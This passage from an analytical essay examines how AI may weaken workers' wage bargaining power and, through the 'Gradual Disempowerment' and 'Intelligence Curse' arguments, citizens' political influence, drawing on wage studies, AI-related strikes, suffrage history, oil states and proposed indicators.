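The formula predicts this pattern of lower pay with no visible loss of jobs. Starting pay should also react before the pay of existing staff, which may be why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found so little change in base pay. The pay losses were largest in junior jobs, at 7.5 per cent by 2026, and affected juniors over 40 as well as young ones.

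Azar and colleagues then measured how much pay affects whether workers leave. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, 1 per cent higher pay reduced departures by about 5.2 per cent before ChatGPT's release and by 2.9 per cent afterwards, so employers could underpay people with less risk of losing them.

However, departures also became less sensitive to pay in the least exposed fifth, where the response fell from 1.9 to about 1.4 per cent. Azar and colleagues use a textbook formula to convert these responses into the gap between what workers add and what they earn. The gap rises from about 10 to 17 per cent of pay in the most exposed fifth, and from about 27 to 37 per cent in the least exposed. It grows proportionally more for the most exposed workers, but by fewer percentage points. Something other than AI, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom, probably weakened workers' bargaining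 power everywhere.

The size of the pay effect is also uncertain. The estimated loss in the official statistics was 6.7 per cent in 2024 and smaller in 2025. Without the statistical weights that make exposed and unexposed occupations more comparable, the average loss since 2023 shrinks from 4.6 per cent to roughly 1.3 per cent. An earlier version of the study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (2025), compared firms instead of occupations and described its evidence as causal, while the revision mostly describes associations. Azar and colleagues also can't tell whether employers need exposed workers less, employers have become choosier, or workers struggle to move into other fields. The study is good evidence that exposed workers' outside options have worsened, but weaker evidence that employers are using AI as a threat.

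### Losing a good job without changing jobs

Pay can also fall when AI can't replace the worker at all. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a firm that can't observe how hard someone works and so has to pay extra for good results. AI makes acceptable work much easier to produce but excellent work only slightly easier. This makes coasting more tempting, so the firm has to offer a larger bonus to prevent it.

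Suppose a careful worker always produces $40 of output, while a careless one succeeds 60 per cent of the time and otherwise produces nothing. Care costs the worker $12 of effort and coasting costs $6. To make care worthwhile, the firm must pay at least

(12 − 6) / (1 − 0.6) = $15

The worker is then $3 better off than without the job, assuming they have no better alternative, and the firm earns $25. If AI lowers the effort costs to $11 and $2, the firm would have to pay $22.50 for careful work, which would leave it $17.50. It earns more, $22 on average, by accepting careless work for $2. The worker loses the $3 premium and the firm's profit falls by $3. AI can still be adopted when both lose, because workers may start using it without asking the firm.

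The worker in this example still does the same task, so neither a job count nor a list of automated tasks would show the loss. Azar and colleagues found lower starting pay with stable employment, which could come from this kind of change or from a threat of replacement.

### Profits, job changes and quitting

If pay stops following a firm's profits, the employer may have found an alternative to its workers. The formula suggests that this is a more specific sign than low pay. Without AI, a rise in output from $50 to $60 an hour raises the wage from $35 to $40. Once AI can do the job for $25, the wage is $22.50 at either level of output, because output (p) no longer appears in the formula. A pay cut also raises profits, so researchers would have to look at profits that rose for an outside reason, such as an unexpected export order. Bonus schemes complicate the comparison because they can tie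 pay to profits even where workers have little power.

Individuals usually use an outside option by changing jobs. *A dismal job market means Americans are stuck with only one option* (Pringle, 2026) cites ADP figures showing that in November 2026 base pay was up 4.8 per cent on the year for people who had changed jobs and 3 per cent for those who had stayed. A shrinking gap would suggest weaker outside options, but slow hiring for any reason also narrows the gap. The gap can also stay wide while workers lose power, if only people with unusually good offers still risk moving.

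Quit rates are similarly hard to interpret, because people quit less when they have nowhere to go, but also when they like their jobs or fear a recession. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that 2.1 per cent of American employees left their jobs voluntarily in October 2026, slightly fewer than the month before. In the same month, vacancies rose by 270,000 in the exposed industries of finance, insurance, and professional and business services combined, while the total across the economy rose by only 214,000. The hiring rate across the economy, however, did not change.

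*Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share* (Cauvel and Pacitti, 2021) uses the cost of losing a job to measure bargaining power. This is closer to the b in the formula than quit rates are, but the cost of losing a job rises in any recession. All of these measures are more useful when researchers compare exposed and unexposed workers at the same firms.

### Workers were losing power before AI

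Union membership is easier to measure. It fell from 20.1 per cent of American employees in 1983 to 10.0 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Unions represented slightly more employees, 11.2 per cent, according to *Union membership up 400,000 in ‘25*, a summary of the official figures by the union council CBCTC. Private-sector membership fell from 16.5 to 5.9 per cent, according to CEPR's *Union membership stagnated in 2025*. Laws, employers' resistance and the decline of manufacturing all affect these numbers. The Bureau also reports that only 1.5 per cent of workers in financial activities and 2.1 per cent in professional and business services belong to a union. Membership in these industries, which are exposed to AI, can hardly fall further, so it would be a poor warning sign of AI's effects.

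Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, argue that a long loss of worker power explains why the labour share fell while profits and company valuations rose. They found lower wages and higher profit shares where workers had less power, using data on individuals, industries and states. Growing monopoly power could also raise profits, but they think it fits poorly with the low unemployment and low inflation of the same decades. In *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, they attribute the loss of power to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage, pressure from shareholders and "ruthless" management, none of which requires AI.

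Older technology may still have contributed. Stansbury and Summers accept that better monitoring of employees could be part of the explanation. In work described by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Ivan Kirov and James Traina estimate that American manufacturing workers earned the full value of what they added to production in 1972 but only half of it by 2014. They attribute the change to technology that let factories keep most of the productivity gains. A further fall in worker power after 2022 could therefore continue an old trend, and only a faster fall among workers exposed to AI would point to a new cause.

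### When a strike still stops work

A strike puts pressure on an employer by reducing output. *Unions and robots* argues that automation weakens strikes because the machines keep running. If machines do 70 per cent of the work and can run without people, a strike stops only 30 per cent of output, and workers must stay out more than three times as long to cause the same loss. But if the workers' 30 per cent includes an essential step, the strike still stops all output, so a few workers who do that step can have more power than a large workforce whose tasks are easy to cover.

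The best measure of workers' bargaining power is how much an employer produces during a strike compared with normal weeks. Stockpiles, managers who fill in and customers' other suppliers also affect this measure. The number of strikes is a much less useful measure, since unions may strike rarely either because they are weak or because employers give in early.

In 2023, Hollywood's writers struck for almost five months and its actors for almost four, and most scripted American production stopped. AI was one of several issues. The resulting contracts restrict AI but don't ban it. The writers' contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-written text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

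In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike and closed American ports from Maine to Texas. They returned to work after three days, when employers offered to raise pay by 62 per cent over six years, but the two sides did not settle their dispute over automation until January 2025. The contract, which runs until September 2030, rules out fully automated terminals but allows some new equipment in return for job guarantees. The dockworkers won faster than the writers partly because ports could not put off handling ships for long, whereas studios had finished films and old programmes to show.

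Video game performers struck over AI from July 2024 until June 2025. Their contract requires consent for digital replicas and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. This protects their bargaining power, since a company could otherwise use their replicas to keep producing new material without them. Existing contracts can also limit how employers introduce AI. In late 2025, an arbitrator found that the news organisation Politico had broken its union contract by introducing AI tools without the required notice.

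### Strength or a closing window?

These concessions could show that workers still have bargaining power. Employers gave up money and control over technology because they could not produce without the people on strike. The dockworkers won a long contract in an industry where automated equipment already existed, so their employers gave up control over technology they could have used.

The same concessions could also show that the chance to win them is shrinking. A union has most reason to demand protection from AI when it expects to be weaker later, and an employer loses little by promising not to use technology that isn't ready. Suppose AI will be able to do the job for $25 from the fourth year onwards. A three-year ban then costs the employer nothing. A six-year ban costs it $12.50 per hour of work in each of the last three years, because it pays a wage of $35 instead of $22.50. A long ban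 on usable technology is therefore better evidence of bargaining power than a short ban on technology that doesn't work yet. By this standard, the port contract is stronger evidence than the three-year Hollywood contracts of 2023, which are more ambiguous.

Higher pay can also lead employers to automate sooner. Fortune (2026) describes research which found that plants with many manual workers in routine tasks were the most likely to respond to Germany's 2015 minimum wage by adopting robots. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD study, estimates that routine workers' pay in the United States might have kept up with pay in low-wage jobs between 1984 and 2015 if union coverage had not fallen. But it also finds that such pay gains may increasingly reduce these occupations' share of employment.

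Protecting older workers' jobs may leave fewer openings for younger workers. Huetsch (2024) argues, using American data since 1980, that unions make layoffs expensive, so firms prepare for automation by hiring fewer newcomers. An occupation can therefore shrink even when a contract guarantees every current job. To tell whether such guarantees reflect lasting or temporary bargaining power, researchers would have to check whether they cover future posts and whether unions can renew them without accepting lower pay.

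Most workers exposed to AI have no union to negotiate such terms, and some may help to train their replacements without knowing it. *The Price of Obsolescence*, a survey experiment with factory workers around Delhi, asks how much extra daily pay they would want for recording their work on camera. It tells only some of them that the footage will train a machine. If the workers who are told ask for much more, employers who don't disclose the purpose are underpaying for the recordings. Workers can refuse to make more recordings, but refusing may give them no bargaining power once the machine has learned the job.

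## From being needed at work to having influence over the state

Workers who lose bargaining power with their employer can still vote, and a government that answers to them can tax the employer's gains from AI and share them out. But some researchers argue that governments answer to people partly because they need people's work, so people could lose their bargaining power and their political influence together. Because no state has ever stopped depending on its people, the evidence comes from history and from countries whose governments depend on their people less than usual.

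### The argument in steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two sources of human influence over governments and firms. People can act deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. They also have influence simply because governments and firms can't function without them. The argument about AI has five steps:

1. States need people to pay taxes, produce what the country uses, and staff the army, police and courts. Firms need them as workers and customers.
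2. Governments and firms therefore benefit from keeping people educated, healthy and cooperative, and people can demand something in return.
3. AI takes over most production and much of the work of soldiers and officials, and taxes on AI profits fund the state.
4. Serving people then brings governments and firms less benefit, and those that still spend heavily on it may fall behind their rivals.
5. People keep their votes and legal rights for a time, but these achieve less and may eventually disappear.

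None of this requires a plot by AI systems or by anyone else.

AI could replace soldiers and police at a different time from other workers. A government can't badly mistreat the groups its soldiers and police come from, and individual soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Both limits would weaken if AI did these jobs, even if almost everyone else still had work. The labour share would hardly change, because soldiers and police are a small part of the workforce.

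The outcome could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live comfortably and elections continue, but voters can no longer change much. Crime may be low and public services excellent, so ordinary statistics would not show their loss of influence. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even though the economy as a whole is rich.

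*Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, part of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), makes a similar argument. The book's title refers to the resource curse, the theory that countries with plentiful oil or minerals tend to have worse governments and poorer citizens. According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power through votes or revolt. AI that replaces workers would remove the first reason. A state that gains nothing from educated workers, for instance, would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

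In a democracy, however, those parents can vote out a government that closes schools. The argument therefore depends on its last step, the claim that votes lose their force when nobody needs the voters' work.

### How workers got the vote

In the nineteenth century, many European elites gave poorer people the vote, although they could expect to pay higher taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites did this to prevent revolution. In their model, the rich could calm a revolt by sharing some of their income, but nobody would believe a promise to keep sharing it once the danger had passed. Extending the vote made the promise credible, because poor voters could then set taxes themselves.

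Suppose poor people earn $10 a day and would have $14 if the rich shared their income. After a revolution they would have $12, because revolution destroys part of the wealth it redistributes. The rich share only in years when a revolt threatens. If revolt threatens in one year out of four, the poor average $11 and would do better to revolt, so the rich have to offer them the vote. If it threatens in three years out of four, the poor average $13 without the vote and have no reason to revolt. A well-organised working class, which can threaten revolt more often, may therefore get welfare payments instead of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party and an early welfare state but became a full democracy only in 1919.

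The British record fits the model fairly well. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform to "prevent the necessity of revolution". After the Reform Act of 1832, about one person in 30 could vote. The Act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and another in 1884 doubled it. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

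This history shows that the power to disrupt can win people the vote, but not that the power came from being needed at work. Poor people in the model never strike. They win concessions because they could seize the property of the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson also report that parliament saw little need for reform in the 1850s and changed its mind by 1867 largely because a sharp economic downturn had made violence more likely. Employers need fewer workers in a downturn, so influence seems to have grown when demand for labour was weak. People who lose their jobs to AI could likewise become a greater threat to a government that can't easily suppress them.

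The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away again, an assumption that AI puts in doubt. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves describe a counterexample in France, where the Second Republic introduced universal male suffrage in 1848 and new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men two years later.

Other motives could explain the reforms, such as changing moral values or parties looking for new supporters, and a few national histories aren't enough to show which motive mattered. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory statistically on European countries between 1820 and 1938. A country's own unrest may have the same causes as its reforms, so they measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could inspire rebels and frighten rulers at home.

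One more such event was associated with a two-point rise in the percentage of men who could vote and 75 per cent higher odds of a major suffrage reform. If the chance of reform in a given year was 4 per cent, it would rise to nearly 7 per cent. Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, urbanisation, war and other influences. They calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the result. This is good evidence that the threat of revolution helped cause reform, though neighbouring countries may also have shared economic shocks or new ideas.

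Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that wars triggered suffrage reforms. That fits the idea that states reward people they need as soldiers, but a lost war can also cause a revolution, as in Germany in 1918.

In their model, AI could affect whether people get the vote even if it took nobody's job. A ruling elite extends the vote when repression would cost it more than democracy. Suppose democracy would cost the elite $100 million in total over future years, and putting down a revolt would cost $120 million. The elite would then extend the vote. If AI surveillance and autonomous weapons cut the cost of repression to $60 million, the elite would put down the revolt instead.

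### Which protests led to democracy

If being needed gives people political power, protests by workers should succeed more often than protests by others. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group dominated each major mass movement against a government between 1900 and 2006. Their summary of the study, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, reports that movements led by industrial workers were the most likely to bring democracy, while peasant movements rarely did. In the study itself, *Who Revolts?* (2019), the result for industrial workers held up well against alternative explanations, but the evidence for the middle class was mixed.

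Dahlum and colleagues suggest that industrial workers succeeded because they could coordinate through unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties. Strikes may also have helped, but the study doesn't separate the power to stop production from the power to organise. Agricultural societies depended on peasants for food, yet the peasants failed, which suggests that being needed is not enough. If workers' success depended on organisation, AI could weaken them politically by emptying the workplaces where they meet, though other organisations could partly replace those workplaces.

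Industrial workers may also have been most active in countries where democracy was already likely. Dahlum and colleagues found a stronger relationship in urban societies than in rural ones, so the result may depend on conditions that industrial work alone did not create.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil states provide a more direct test of whether governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

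Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that earlier studies confused the effect of oil with lasting differences between countries. A country with weak institutions, for example, might both remain a dictatorship and fail to develop any industry except oil. So they looked at how each country changed as its resource income changed, using data from 1800 to 2006. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, more resource income seemed to go with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

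In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without it became democratic more than twice as often. When they counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person as oil states, the difference was fivefold.

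They also found that Haber and Menaldo's comparison of 53 countries was flawed because it compared oil states only with their own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. Foreign companies had previously kept much of the oil profits. According to one estimate they cite, governments' share rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. This explanation supports the idea that a government's independence from taxpayers matters, although Andersen and Ross acknowledge they lacked the data to prove it.

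The size of the effect is uncertain. An additional $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Even after 1984, oil explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in oil producers' scores, so political systems depend mostly on other factors.

The history of oil suggests that it matters who receives the profits from AI. If AI companies keep most of the money and pay little tax, the government still has to tax people. Many oil states similarly had limited revenue of their own before nationalisation. *Position* proposes a tax on AI, which would help pay for schools and pensions but also make the government less dependent on workers.

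The evidence is much weaker for countries that are already democratic. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find oil income helps dictatorships survive but has no effect on democracies on average. The research therefore gives more support to the fear that AI revenue could help dictators stay in power than to the fear that it would turn democracies into dictatorships.

Dictators with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two countries with similar resource income, each under one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog find that credible threats of revolt led rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply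 that a ruler can withdraw such concessions later, and that AI surveillance and drones would make revolt less threatening.

### Could democracy outlast the need for workers?

The simplest objection to the argument is that a person's influence doesn't depend on having a job. Pensioners no longer work, yet governments in many democracies hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Students and parents at home also keep their political rights without earning a wage.

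A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners are protected because the state still depends on workers. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire, and a government that abolished elections to save on pensions would also provoke the people who run the economy and the army. Pensioners would lose that protection if nobody worked. This reply explains why the example of pensioners doesn't settle the question, but it provides no evidence that votes would lose their influence.

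Norway shows that public wealth can replace some income from work without destroying democracy. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of the state's revenue. Drago and Laine report that Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Paying out 3 per cent of the fund each year would give everyone at least $9,000. If a similar fund owned shares in AI companies, people could benefit from AI without working.

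But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. They take this as a warning that few countries could copy Norway. It also suggests that strong institutions in existing democracies can survive a change in where public money comes from. Still, Norway has always needed workers. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people run its oil industry, army and civil service.

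Sharing wealth through the state also makes people depend on it in a new way. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if people live on public payments, the government has economic power over them, rather than them having it over the government. When a government needs taxes, it loses money if citizens stop cooperating, but when it pays their income, it can threaten to cut them off. Owning shares privately would make people more independent, though they would still rely on the state to enforce their property rights.

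Drago and Laine also doubt that governments would share the wealth at all. They cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for the claim that large reductions in inequality have always followed total war, revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. This is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's figures for England and Wales, where inequality fell sharply between 1871 and 1901 without any of these disasters. Politics can evidently reduce inequality a great deal, though in Acemoglu and Robinson's account the fear of revolution helped bring about the political changes that did so.

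Courts, constitutions and moral norms may also protect people regardless of what they earn. Judges can rule against a government on behalf of someone who pays no tax. The usual reply is that these institutions developed while states needed workers and soldiers, so nobody knows whether they can survive without that need. They also depend on judges, officials and police officers, who interpret the rules and can refuse to break them. Replacing those people with AI could weaken legal protections even in an economy where most people still work.

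But institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. Drago and Laine still expect change, mainly because states compete. If one country spends its AI revenue on its people and another spends it on more computing power and weapons, the second may come to dominate the first. This pressure would be weaker if the leading states agreed on limits, or if looking after people cost little compared with total output. Suppose a basic income takes 20 per cent of national income today. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same payments would take only 2 per cent, so even a competitive state could afford them. But the state could make these payments without giving people any power, which would be relative disempowerment.

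The objections show that people can keep their influence without a job and, at least partly, without a government that depends on taxes from work. They don't show that people would keep it if they became unnecessary for production, revenue and enforcement at the same time. There is no historical example of that, so the evidence doesn't justify confidence either way.

### An index of human economic power

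Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, proposes a number for how much economic power people have left. It is people's share of all labour income, counting AI's work as labour:

human economic power = people's wages / (people's wages + income earned by AI labour)

If people earn $6 trillion and AI labour earns $2 trillion, the index is 75 per cent. In Stiefenhofer's calculation it falls towards zero as AI does more of the work. But he reaches this result by assuming that wages fall exponentially as AI labour grows. The production function in his paper implies something else. It is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input receives a fixed share of income however much of it firms use. If that share is 40 per cent for people and 20 per cent for AI labour, the index stays at

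0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 67 per cent

The predicted collapse therefore comes from the added assumption and not from the model of production.

The index can also rise when people's position gets worse. If the price of the AI labour in the first example halves while firms use the same amount, payments for it fall to $1 trillion and the index rises from 75 to 86 per cent, even though cheaper AI usually weakens workers' bargaining power. If AI labour is free, the index is 100 per cent as long as anyone earns a wage.

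As a measure of political influence, the index leaves out even more. It excludes income from shares and public payments, so it would be the same whether everyone owned the AI or only one person did. It also excludes votes, courts and the ability to protest. Before AI existed, the index was 100 per cent in every country, democratic or not, so it can't explain any past difference in political power. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests recording AI's share of GDP separately from both labour and capital, which would be a more useful statistic as long as it wasn't treated as a measure of influence.

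### Signs in public finances

If the argument is right, one early sign should be a fall in the share of public revenue that comes from taxing work. In the 2024 fiscal year, payroll taxes supplied about 35 per cent of American federal revenue, personal income tax about half, and corporate tax about a tenth. Some of the personal income tax was on dividends and capital gains rather than work. In 2022, according to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By this measure, these governments are still far from relying mainly on company profits for revenue.

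The revenue share would respond to AI gradually. Suppose a government taxes income from work at 30 per cent and income from capital at 15 per cent, and never changes these rates:

| Labour share of national income | Total tax revenue, as a share of national income | Part of revenue that comes from work |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 75% |
| 45% | 22% | 62% |
| 20% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 16% | 10% |

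Work still provides most of the revenue after the labour share has dropped by a quarter. Unless the economy has grown, the government has a third less money in the last row than in the first, so it would probably raise taxes on capital long before then. That would further lower the share of revenue that comes from work. Raising taxes on wages instead would hide the change for a while.

*Position* gives a formula, from work by Korinek and Lockwood, for the most that taxes on labour could raise as a share of GDP:

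maximum = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue from taxing work is 46 per cent of GDP when the labour share is 60 per cent, but 18 per cent when the labour share is 20 per cent. Governments collect far less than 46 per cent of GDP from work today, so they have room to raise rates to keep this revenue up. A stable revenue share therefore wouldn't prove that the labour share was stable.

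Drago and Laine propose watching for the point at which national budgets look more like those of resource states than like the OECD average. Their examples show how loosely revenue is tied to influence:

| Country | Main resource | Approximate share of state revenue | Political system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Oil | 30% | Established democracy |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Minerals | 33% | Long history of conflict and authoritarian rule |
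| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% | Monarchy in which the king holds most power |

Norway and Congo depend on resources to almost the same degree, yet their citizens have very different levels of influence. A change in a country's revenue share may also have nothing to do with AI. A stock market boom raises revenue from capital gains tax, a government may cut payroll taxes to help workers, and an ageing population has fewer wage earners.

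Taxes on consumption are harder still to interpret. If the government gives everyone $1,000 a month and takes back $200 in sales tax, the budget shows revenue from ordinary people, but the government doesn't depend on them for it. The same problem affects household spending, which *Gradual Disempowerment* puts at about 70 per cent of American GDP. Firms need customers, but people could keep spending at that level on public payments alone. A better statistic would subtract the public payments each household receives from the taxes it pays, and separate taxes on work from taxes on savings and shares.

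Other possible signs are closer to the exercise of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking the complexity of laws and AI's role in writing them, judging cases and running security forces. Long, complicated laws are a weak sign, since people wrote plenty of them before AI. The number of police and soldiers is also ambiguous, because a state can cut its army for peaceful reasons. It would be more informative to know which actions, such as arresting a protester or cutting off someone's income, a government can carry out without the help of anyone who could refuse.

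Even these signs concern the means of influence. To test whether being needed gives people influence, researchers would have to examine what governments do. They could compare regions where AI has sharply reduced the demand for labour with similar regions where it hasn't, and check whether public spending and new laws follow voters' wishes as closely in the first group as in the second. Finding no difference would count against the argument, though only for a state that still needed most of its people.
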